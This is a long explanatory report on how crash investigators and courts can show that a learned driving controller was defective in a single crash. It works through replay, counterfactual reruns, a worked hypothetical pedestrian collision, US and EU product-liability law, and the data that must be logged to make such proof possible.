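# Proving that a learned controller was defective in a crash: simulation replay and counterfactual testing

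## What does it mean to say that a learned controller was defective in one crash?

A learned controller is software that turns sensor data into driving actions through a mapping, called a policy, that its developers have trained wholly or partly from data. Such software steers and brakes robotaxis and many private cars. When one of these cars hits somebody, the injured person, an insurer, a crash investigator or a court may want to know whether the software behaved defectively in that event. Crash rates over millions of miles are evidence of whether the software is safe in general, but they cannot explain why one car braked late on one night. To investigate a single crash, people use the data the car recorded, simulations that replay the event, tests that change one thing and run it again, and comparisons with a driver who would have handled the situation properly.

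### From sensor data to steering and braking

Many systems split driving into a chain of modules. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for finding the causes of automated-driving accidents, describes the usual arrangement. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A perception module picks out objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. A prediction module estimates where they will move, a planning module plots a path, and a control module converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these modules may contain a neural network, and each has hundreds of adjustable settings, such as the distance at which the car reacts to an obstacle. Baidu's Apollo system has more than 1,100 settings in all. The modules pass messages to one another, so an investigator with the right logs can check whether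 the perception module detected a pedestrian and, if so, whether the planned path took account of her.

In an end-to-end system, developers train every step from sensor data to driving output together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual training as two stages. The network first learns to imitate recorded human driving. Developers then use reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward that favours outcomes such as wider safety margins, and concentrate on rare or dangerous situations, many of them simulated. According to the paper, Tesla switched to an end-to-end system in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

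*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) describes a small research model that plans a car's path from one front camera image, the last four seconds of the car's motion, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, estimates how far each departs from what a human driver would have done, and outputs the path with the lowest estimate. The planner has no written rule for braking when a pedestrian appears. If it brakes, that is because training has adjusted the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that slower paths get lower estimates when the image contains a pedestrian.

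The boundary between modular and end-to-end designs is blurred. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many end-to-end systems still compute intermediate results, such as lists of objects or maps of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because their developers train every part towards the final driving plan. Even so, an end-to-end system usually gives a crash investigator less evidence to examine. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) notes that the clear interfaces that once let engineers test one module at a time disappear as the architecture becomes unified.

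### Who was driving?

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary, which has six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature helps with both while the human supervises. In this report, "driver assistance" means Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. From Level 3 upwards, an "automated driving system" performs the complete driving task within set conditions, although at Level 3 a human must take over when prompted. Waymo's robotaxis, at Level 4, are the best-known example. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment.

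A level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 one minute and Level 0 the next. After a crash, somebody has to establish which features were on. The level does not determine who is liable. An older SAE summary, *automated driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

Each feature also has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which its developer designed it to work. One feature may be for motorway traffic jams, another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, treats the level and the domain together as the developer's promise to the public.

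A supervising human makes it harder to prove a defect, because every crash then has at least two possible causes. SAE International says that a driver who neglects to watch the road "still has the role of driver". Yet Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the newest supervised systems as completing entire city journeys, in most cases, without any help from that driver.

The lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 shows how hard it can be to tell what failed. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides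 Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had switched off the automatic braking. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. Both sides accepted that a driver doing his job could have avoided or mitigated the collision.

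The plaintiffs also had arguments that did not depend on the missing brake command. Tesla's manual reserved the steering feature for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee activate it on a two-lane rural road, which they argued was a defect in itself. The judge let the design-defect claim go to trial because an injury can have more than one legal cause.

### An error is not yet a defect

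Every trained controller makes errors at some rate. Gagvani and colleagues' planner did better than the three others they compared it with, but its chosen path still differed from the recorded human path by 1.40 metres on average. When they ranked its 50 candidate paths by closeness to the human's, the one it picked came about 17th on average. Most of these differences would do no harm, and some of the planner's paths may have been just as good as the human's. The more worrying errors come in rare situations, where imitation training has few examples to draw on. Guan and colleagues describe how errors can also compound, because a small deviation can take the car into a situation that hardly occurs in the training data, where the next output may be even worse.

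Whether a detection failure leads to a crash depends largely on luck. Suppose one controller fails to detect a pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters and another fails once in 1,000. The better controller's single failure may come when someone is standing in the lane, while the worse one's failures all come when the pedestrian is still on the pavement. Only the better controller would then crash, and judging the two by that crash would rank them in the wrong order.

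A defect is a shortcoming in the product measured against some standard, not the harmful output itself. Legal tests of defect apply different standards, but under none of them is a crash sufficient by itself. Under Florida law, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida restated it, a manufacturer is not "an insurer of all foreseeable accidents" involving its products. A claim about one crash also usually applies to many cars, because cars running the same software version normally share the same weights. The judge in the Florida case dismissed the plaintiffs' manufacturing defect claim because they had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot departed from Tesla's intended design.

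A controller with an excellent overall record can still have a serious design defect. For example, it might drive very well by day but regularly fail to detect people in dark clothing at night. Whether it was defective in a particular crash depends on how it performs in similar situations, and the crash itself is one data point about that.

### Why reading the software seldom settles the matter

With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes find the faulty line by reading the code. This tends to fail for learned controllers, as Feng and colleagues illustrate with LAV, an open-source driving system that had won a simulated driving competition in 2021. In one simulated run, the car stopped in the middle of a roundabout, with no red light and nothing in its way. In the relevant code, a neural network turns the camera image into a probability that the car should brake, and a written rule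 applies the brakes if that probability exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead triggered the stop, but nothing in that code connects the two. From that angle, the truck resembled a red traffic light in some way, and the network's output hovered around 0.2.

The researchers found this out by rerunning the event. The car drove through when they deleted the truck, and also when they restored the truck and raised the threshold to 0.5. Raising the speed limit in the settings made no difference. One could still argue about whether the fault lay in the network or in the threshold (a threshold of 0.5 might cause trouble at a real red light), but the reruns provide some evidence for settling that.

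Researchers are trying to read the network's weights instead. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's internal activity as a set of features, only some of them active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can recognise. Motzkus and Bernhard applied it to two driving networks and found features that respond to a car ahead. One of these also affected the network's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a close lead car and a junction often occur together in the data. Suppressing features linked to errors improved the driving scores, which suggests that the features influence the network's behaviour. But Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary of labelled features "generally not feasible".

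Gagvani and colleagues tested the method more directly. They edited camera images to add a pedestrian or a stop sign, or to turn a green light red, and noted which internal features responded. Then they turned up those features by hand to see whether the planner braked harder. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of interventions, where chance would give about half, and the correlation between the two measurements was weak, at 0.17. The result is interesting as research, but it is thin proof that a particular feature caused a particular car to brake late. For now, these methods are better for suggesting tests than for replacing them.

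### Four findings and one invented crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) on a city street at night. A pedestrian steps into its lane 35 metres ahead and stays there. The car starts to brake two seconds later and hits her. Assume that it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the maximum that Gagvani and colleagues set for their planner. With initial speed v and deceleration a, it needs v²/2a, or 12.25 metres, to stop. If braking begins with only d metres left, the impact speed is √(v² − 2ad).

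| Braking begins after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 28 m | Stops about 16 m short |
| 1.6 s | 12.6 m | Stops just short |
| 1.8 s | 9.8 m | Hits her at about 23 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 7 m | Hits her at about 33 km/h |

Anyone who says the controller was defective in this crash, and that the defect caused the injury, has to establish four things: what the controller did; that the act came from the controller rather than from the driver, the hardware or the road; that the act fell below a standard; and that acting properly would have prevented or lessened the harm. Proving any of the first three does not prove the next.

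Suppose the car's log contains the controller's brake command, time-stamped two seconds after the pedestrian stepped out. That establishes what the controller did, which a record of the car's speed could not do, because a late command and a slow brake can produce much the same speed record. But if the camera had frozen for a second and a half, and the network issued the command within half a second of receiving the first image with the pedestrian in it, the late braking came from the hardware. There may also be a complaint that the car kept driving with a frozen camera, but that would need its own proof.

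Suppose the camera and brakes worked and nobody touched the pedals, so the delay came from the network. Glare from an oncoming car may still have hidden the pedestrian until she was 14 metres away, a second and a half after she stepped out. In that case, even a very alert driver who reacted in half a second would have braked at the same moment as the car. Measured against that driver, the controller did nothing wrong, though it is debatable whether a human is the right comparison for a car with radar or lidar.

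Without the glare, and with the pedestrian under a street lamp, a network that failed to detect her would fall below almost any standard. Yet the failure might have made no difference to the outcome. If she had run out from behind a parked van 7 metres ahead, the car would have reached her in half a second, before a controller with a half-second delay could begin to slow it. In the crash as first described, the failure did matter. Braking 0.4 seconds sooner would have prevented the collision, and braking 0.2 seconds sooner would have cut the impact speed from 33 to 23 km/h and the car's energy at impact by more than half.

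Replay is the main way to test the first parts of such an account. An engineer reruns the same version of the software on the recorded event, either by feeding it the recorded sensor data and reading its outputs, or by letting it drive a simulated copy of the car. If the brake command is again two seconds late on good camera images, the engineer has reason to suspect the network. If the command comes promptly, the engineer has reason to check the camera, the pedals and the log more closely.

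A counterfactual test reruns the event with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. An engineer could remove the glare, lift the driver's foot off the accelerator, or swap in a controller that brakes after one second. The table above is a crude version that varies only the moment of braking. It assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. In a real test, the engineer would have to justify that assumption, because a pedestrian who noticed the car slowing might have stopped, jumped back, or kept walking and cleared the lane before the car arrived.

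## What must a claimant prove in law?

Suppose the pedestrian hit at 33 km/h sues the company that made the car. In the United States, her claim would fall mainly under product-liability law, which varies by state. Many state courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. She would have to show that the car was more likely than not defective, and that the defect more likely than not caused her injury. She would also have to choose which kind of defect to allege, because each requires different proof.

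### Which kind of defect is a badly trained network?

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a badly welded brake pedal in one car. A design defect is a fault in the intended design, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction that leaves the product unsafe. A manufacturing defect is usually the easiest to argue, because the maker is liable however careful it was and the claimant doesn't have to explain how it should have designed the car.

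A badly trained network fits the design category best, because every car with that software version has the same weights. Courts usually test for a manufacturing defect by comparing the unit that failed with its specifications and with other units, which is why the manufacturing claim over the Key Largo crash failed. A claimant might argue that the engineers intended the car to brake for pedestrians, so a network that doesn't brake for them departs from the intended design. But this argument would turn almost every design error into a manufacturing defect, because hardly any engineer intends a product to hurt people.

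A manufacturing claim would suit a corrupted software download or a camera that the factory mounted two degrees off. An engineer can check for a corrupted download by comparing a digital fingerprint of the software in the crashed car with that of the official release. If the fingerprints match, the claimant probably has a design case.

Warning claims matter more for driver assistance, where a person has to know when to take over, than for robotaxis, where nobody is at the wheel and a better warning would rarely have changed the outcome. An injured pedestrian who never saw the manual can still argue that a clearer warning would have kept the driver's eyes on the road. Carmakers answer that the danger was obvious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes that argument about distracted driving, in support of Tesla's appeal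 of a jury verdict against it over a crash in Key Largo.

### Two tests of a design

Courts use two main tests for design defects, and some states accept either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect", in the words of Florida's Supreme Court as quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The test covers intended use and any other use the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

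The consumer-expectations test works well when the car does something nobody would accept, such as driving through a red light in clear weather. It works less well for the invented crash, because ordinary people have no settled view of how far away a car should recognise someone in dark clothing at night. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court confined the test to cases where users' everyday experience is enough to judge the design. A dispute about the range of a pedestrian detector might well fall outside it.

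Who has to prove what also varies. According to the Daily Journal's *Autonomous vehicles* (2023), California's two tests apply to self-driving software as well as to hardware. Once a claimant in California shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Trejo*, reproduced in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, the Nevada Supreme Court refused to require claimants to prove an alternative design. It reasoned that this would burden them even where no reasonable alternative exists, or where the defendant controls all the information about the design. The second reason applies strongly to trained networks, because the maker usually holds the weights, the training data and the tools for running them.

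### What would a safer controller have been?

In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, our pedestrian has several candidates. The most direct is a retrained version of the same network. Her expert might add more images of pedestrians at night, train again, and run both versions on the crash. The new version would have to handle more than this one event, because a network trained on the crash itself could pass simply by fitting it. The expert would also have to show that the new version doesn't cause too much harm elsewhere, since a test on this crash alone shows only that the crash could have been avoided. Suppose that over 100 million kilometres, the released network causes four serious pedestrian injuries at night and ten minor rear-end collisions through needless braking, while the retrained network causes one such injury and sixteen such collisions. A jury would then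 weigh three fewer serious injuries against six more minor collisions and the cost of retraining.

A written rule is easier to propose. For example, the car could brake whenever the radar reports a solid object in its lane within stopping distance, regardless of the network's output. Changing a threshold is simpler still, but, as in the roundabout example, it may fix one error and cause another. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argues that automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane would make cars brake for phantom threats and get hit from behind. The objection is reasonable, and an expert can test it by counting the false alarms.

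The alternative could also be another sensor, such as a thermal camera. Cost is then an obstacle for the claimant, and a car is not defective merely because it lacks a safer option that is on the market. CLM describes a New Jersey case, *Berkowski v. Honda* (2025), about a crash that killed two people. The claim was that a 2016 Honda CR-V was defective because it lacked lane-departure warnings and lane-keeping assistance, which Honda fitted to more expensive versions. The appeals court upheld a judgment for Honda entered without a trial. In October 2013, Toyota (2013) reported that a Los Angeles jury had rejected a similar claim that a 2006 Camry was defective because it lacked a brake override, a system that cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals.

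Finally, the maker could have limited where or how the system runs. A claimant can propose such a limit without looking inside the network. If the controller performs badly on unlit streets, the software could block its use there. In a driver-assistance system, the limit could apply to the driver instead. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a Key Largo crash that an expert argued would have been prevented by locking the inattentive driver out of Autopilot for longer. Causation is hard to prove for such proposals, since a driver without the system might have crashed too.

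The alternative usually has to have been available at the time. Florida's statute, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites, fixes the comparison at the state of the art when the maker built the product. That rule suits a car whose design stays the same after it leaves the factory, but it is harder to apply to a car built in 2023 that was running a network released in 2026. A claimant could argue that the relevant date is the software's release. Some legislators want to write such limits into law specifically for automated cars. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 292*, passed in 2026, refers to alternative technologies available at the time of manufacture and gives makers a defence if they meet certain state-of-the-art standards. The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), as filed, would require claimants to provide "clear and convincing evidence", a heavier burden than the usual more-likely-than-not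 standard.

### Can the claimant use the company's own fix?

Companies often retrain their software after a serious crash, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely prevents claimants from using the improved version to prove that a better design was possible. If a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the earlier injury less likely, the claimant may not use it to prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

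Under Rule 407, a judge may admit the update for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes it, proving that a safer design was feasible. A company can often avoid the second exception by conceding feasibility. The rule covers only fixes released after the crash. If the crash happened in May, the rule would cover a fix released in June but not one released in March, even if the car had not yet received the March fix. State courts follow their own rules, and California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not cover strict-liability claims.

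Many federal courts also distinguish the repair from the investigation that led to it, so the company's own replay of the crash may be admissible even when the retrained network is not. Rule 407 does not stop the claimant's expert from independently building a similar alternative, if she can get the data and computing power.

### Inferring a defect without naming it

When nobody can identify the fault, Section 3 of the *Restatement* lets a jury infer a defect from the incident itself. The incident must be of a kind that product defects ordinarily cause, and other causes must not fully explain it in the particular case. Lawyers often call this the malfunction theory. Idaho's version, as FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) describes it, requires evidence of a malfunction and an absence of evidence of a reasonable secondary cause. The claimant in that case blamed an electrical-therapy device,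 but the pad used in her treatment had probably been thrown away.

The main software precedent comes from lawsuits over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated on their own. One claimant, Ida St. John, crashed her 2005 Camry in Georgia in April 2009. She testified that the car sped up when she took her foot off the brake, and that the brakes then failed to stop it. Toyota suggested that she had pressed the wrong pedal. Her experts pointed to weaknesses in the throttle software and proposed alternatives, including a brake override, but could not prove which fault had occurred.

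The federal judge James Selna held that under Georgia law a claimant need not identify one precise defect when the evidence shows a malfunction and the product cannot record its own failures (Midpage, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration*, 2013). He found "triable issues of fact" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2013) and let the design and warning claims go to trial. This meant that a jury could find for the claimant, but he did not decide whether the car was defective.

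Selna was much stricter about a specific theory. He excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not. In August 2013, his court had already struck out a supplemental report on that bug by Michael Barr, the claimant's software expert (*St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2013). A claimant could therefore reach a jury without naming the fault, but an expert who named one was expected to test it.

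A jury in Oklahoma accepted a similar theory that October. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in September 2007 when it sped through an intersection and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013), this was the first jury to accept that faulty electronics could make a Toyota accelerate without a command. The parties settled the next day, before the jury decided on punitive damages, as the Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013) reports.

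Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents claimants, describes a 150-foot skid mark from a locked rear wheel. The mark weakened the main rival explanation, that the driver simply mistook the accelerator for the brake, but it did not identify a bug.

Both Toyota cases help a claimant against a learned controller, though perhaps less than they first appear to. A car that accelerates while its brakes are applied has plainly malfunctioned, but human drivers also brake late for pedestrians at night, so a controller doing the same is weaker evidence of a defect. The inference would be stronger if a robotaxi drove into a stationary, well-lit lorry with nothing blocking its sensors.

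Better recording can also prevent a claimant from relying on a malfunction to infer a defect. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Co* (2025), a dispute about an airbag, the District Court of the Virgin Islands noted that recorded data would typically settle such a case. The car's module had failed to record some of the data, but according to law.co, the court still refused to apply the malfunction theory because the claimant had access to the car and the module. It added that 14 years of use, several owners and earlier accidents would have undermined the inference anyway. If a modern automated car's logs are intact, a court might reasonably ask why the claimant has not replayed the event.

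### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A claimant who proves a defect must still prove that it caused her injury. Under the usual "but for" test, she must show that the injury probably would not have happened without the defect. The Eleventh Circuit's *Riley v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025) shows how exacting this test can be. Barrett Riley, aged 18, drove a Tesla Model S into a curve at 116 miles per hour, lost control and hit several objects. The impacts crushed part of the battery, which caught fire, and the fire killed him. His father claimed, among other things, that the battery pack should have contained a fire-retardant material that swells when hot.

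The father's expert, Ralph White, testified that this material could have stopped the fire from spreading to undamaged batteries. He never testified that Riley would have survived the fire that the crushed batteries had already started. The appeals court upheld judgment for Tesla on this claim because no reasonable jury could find from that evidence that the material would probably have saved Riley.

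White's other theory, that the battery cells had walls too thin to withstand a crash, failed earlier, when the trial judge excluded it. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the exclusion. White had first analysed the wrong battery, had not measured the cells he took away with him, and could not justify his proposed minimum of 0.2 millimetres. The only measurement of a cell from Riley's car was 0.21 millimetres, which is above that minimum. He had also ignored the details of the crash, so he could not tell the jury whether cells with thicker walls would have survived it. A simulation expert who tests the wrong software version, or a generic pedestrian crossing instead of the actual one, is open to much the same objections.

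In the invented crash, but-for causation is straightforward if a proper controller would have stopped in time. If it would only have cut the impact speed from 33 to 23 km/h, the claimant would need medical evidence about what the lower speed would have spared her. Had she died, her family could put the question in terms of risk. Let p₃₃ be the risk of death at the higher speed and p₂₃ the risk at the lower one, and assume that anyone who would die at 23 km/h would also die at 33. The probability that a person killed at 33 km/h would have survived at 23 is then 1 − p₂₃/p₃₃. If the risks were 10% and 4%, this would be 60%, enough to meet the more-likely-than-not standard. If they were 10% and 6%, it would be 40%, and the claim for her death would fail even though the defect had made death more likely. (These percentages are invented, and real experts would also argue about her age and where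 the car struck her.)

Riley's father asked the court for a more relaxed test, under which a defect need only be a "substantial factor" in the injury. Florida courts reserve that test for independent causes, each of which could have produced the whole injury by itself. The standard example is a victim with two gunshot wounds, each fatal on its own. Neither shot passes the but-for test, because the other would have killed him anyway, yet excusing both would be absurd. A missing fire retardant cannot start a fire, so the court treated its absence as dependent on the crushed batteries and kept to the but-for test.

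Most crashes with driver assistance would fall under the but-for test too. If an attentive driver would have stopped, and a working controller would also have stopped, both failures were necessary for the crash. Each is therefore a but-for cause, and the jury can divide the blame. The jury in Riley's case did so on a separate claim that Tesla's mechanics had negligently removed a speed limiter. It assessed the damages at $10.5 million and put 1% of the fault on Tesla, so Tesla owed $105,000.

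The harder case is when the car's network never commands the brakes and its brakes have independently failed. Correcting either fault alone would not have prevented the collision. A claimant could argue for the substantial-factor test, though under the reasoning in *Riley* a court could treat a failure to brake as dependent on other causes.

### Judging the computer as a driver

All this makes for expensive litigation over what may be an ordinary traffic accident. If a human driver runs a red light and hits someone, the injured person can sue for negligence without proposing a better design. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), law professor William Widen and automated-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman suggest treating automated cars similarly. Legislatures would create a legal category of "computer driver", and an injured person could sue the manufacturer for the computer's negligent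 driving. Their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* sets the standard as the care expected of an "attentive and unimpaired Human Driver" in similar circumstances.

Under this approach, our pedestrian would not have to find an alternative design and would have much less need to examine the network. She would still have to prove the same four things about the crash, with a careful human driver as the standard. A breach of a traffic law might be enough to prove negligence, as it often is for human drivers.

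The proposal also prevents a company from using its fleet's safety record to answer a claim about one crash. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk. The comparison is persuasive for an obvious violation but less so for a borderline perception error, where a record over millions of similar encounters may be the best evidence of whether the controller is reasonably careful. The argument also leaves much room to dispute what a careful human would have seen, particularly at night.

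Driver assistance complicates the claim further because the human driver can also be negligent. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose four operating modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) with rules for when responsibility passes from machine to human. They want to stop manufacturers from using the complexity of shared driving as a general defense against liability.

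Opponents consider special rules premature. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), testimony on a bill that would cover both product defects and negligent operation, argues that ordinary tort law can adapt, that no evidence yet shows that it is inadequate, and that new rules could deter companies from deploying cars that are safer than human drivers. It cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. That figure supports deployment, but it does not address how an injured person can prove her case at reasonable cost. Some states have already adopted limited special rules. Tennessee treats the automated system as the car's legal driver when deciding the owner's liability, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel*.

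### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability directive, makes claims easier to prove, and expressly counts software as a product. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant therefore does not have to propose an alternative design, although one may still be useful evidence.

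Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and several that it lists matter for learned controllers. They include the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, reasonably foreseeable use, safety requirements and recalls. They also include the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, which can come long after the sale if the manufacturer can still send updates. A better later version does not by itself make the old one defective, but unlike Rule 407, the directive does not generally bar the use of that version as evidence.

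A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes that defence where software under the manufacturer's control caused the defect, including through a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this argument. For a trained network, the two sides might dispute whether "discover" means finding the particular failure or knowing how to test for failures of that sort.

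Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. In the invented crash, a street video showing the late braking might be enough. She could then seek logs, sensor recordings and perhaps access to the software version. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges must consider trade secrets, which they can protect with confidentiality measures. Judges can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which a hard disk of unlabelled binary files might not satisfy. The company can also seek disclosure from the claimant, for instance if it needs her phone records to answer her claim.

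Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but creates presumptions in her favour. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that it had to disclose;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

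Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. A collision with a pedestrian would seem to be typical of a failure to detect pedestrians.

A further presumption applies if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its causal link to the damage, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. She then need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. A network with millions of weights and no readable rule for braking seems to be the sort of product the drafters had in mind. But a company might reply that the difficulty is not excessive, because the claimant can replay the crash without understanding the weights. The company can also rebut any of these presumptions,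 perhaps with a replay that shows the network braking promptly on good camera images.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The court held that a device could count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty if it belonged to a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal. A claimant might apply this reasoning to cars that share a software version that fails to detect pedestrians unusually often. The analogy is imperfect because a pacemaker patient faces a constant risk of device failure, while a pedestrian encounters the car only once.

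The directive also helps a bystander hurt by a car with an inattentive driver. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage, such as the driver's, does not reduce the company's liability to her, but her own fault can. In the invented crash, the company might argue that she stepped out carelessly.

The new rules apply to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date brought forward by one day in a May 2026 correction. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so the old rules will cover many of the cars in crashes for some years. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that, with few exceptions, are neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national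 law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

### Matching the tests to the evidence

| Legal test | Technical evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | A software fingerprint that differs from the official release, or a sensor outside its specified tolerance |
| Inadequate warning | Logs of the alerts the driver received, with evidence that a clearer alert would have changed the driver's behaviour |
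| Consumer expectations | Video and matching logs of a failure that ordinary users would recognise, with the maker's statements about what the car could do |
| Risk-utility | Reruns of the crash with an alternative available at the time, plus results from many other situations showing its side effects |
| Malfunction inference | Logs and inspections that rule out the driver, the road and later damage to the car |
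| But-for causation | Reruns that correct only the defect, with medical evidence if the collision still happens at a lower speed |
| Substantial factor, in Florida | Reruns showing that each of two independent faults would have caused the whole injury alone |
| Negligent computer driver | Proof that the computer was driving, and a comparison with an attentive human in the same situation, or a clear breach of traffic law |
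| EU disclosure, Article 9 | Video, witness accounts or basic crash data that make the claim plausible |
| EU presumptions, Article 10 | Proof of an obvious malfunction or a breach of safety rules, or, in a technically difficult case, reruns that make a defect or its causal link likely |

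## What data must be recorded, and who can get it?

Most of the technical evidence in the table above comes from logs or reruns, and an engineer can rerun a crash only if someone kept the necessary data. The law requires manufacturers to record only a small part of this data. They often choose to record much more, but an injured pedestrian may have to go to court to get it.

### What a faithful replay needs

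Suppose an expert wants to rerun the invented crash on the software that was driving the car. She would need:

- The raw sensor data, meaning the camera images and any radar or lidar readings as the network received them. Compressed video is a weaker substitute because compression changes the pixels. The recording also has to start early enough, since many networks use the previous few seconds as well as the latest image.
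- The exact software, including the network's weights, the settings, the map and the calibration of each sensor. A version number helps only if the company has kept a working copy of that version.
- The messages between parts of the system, such as the list of detected objects, the planned path and the brake command. With these she can check whether her rerun matches what happened on the road, and where the delay arose.
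- Accurate timing. A few tenths of a second decide the outcome of the invented crash, so if the camera's clock and the brake log's clock disagree by that much, the answer could change.
- The driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, and a record of which features were on.
- Any commands from remote operators, the staff who help robotaxis out of confusing situations from a distance. If one of them told the car to proceed, a rerun without that command would be testing a different event.

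These records matter even more in a driverless car because, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes, the driving system may be "the only witness" of the collision. That document defines a common format for such records, but it is a voluntary standard.

### The ordinary crash recorder

Almost every new car has an event data recorder, usually inside the unit that controls the airbags. The recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, continually overwriting them, and saves them permanently when it detects a crash. In the United States, the rules are in Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted in 2006. Part 563 doesn't require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but if they fit one to a light vehicle, it must record 15 items, and they must make a tool for downloading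 the data commercially available. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), about 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a compliant recorder.

Only three of the 15 required items track how the car was driven before the impact: speed, throttle or accelerator pedal position, and whether the brake was on. Four optional items, including steering, follow the same schedule if the manufacturer records them. The required items do not include what the car's sensors detected or whether driver assistance was on, although some manufacturers voluntarily record the status of automatic emergency braking.

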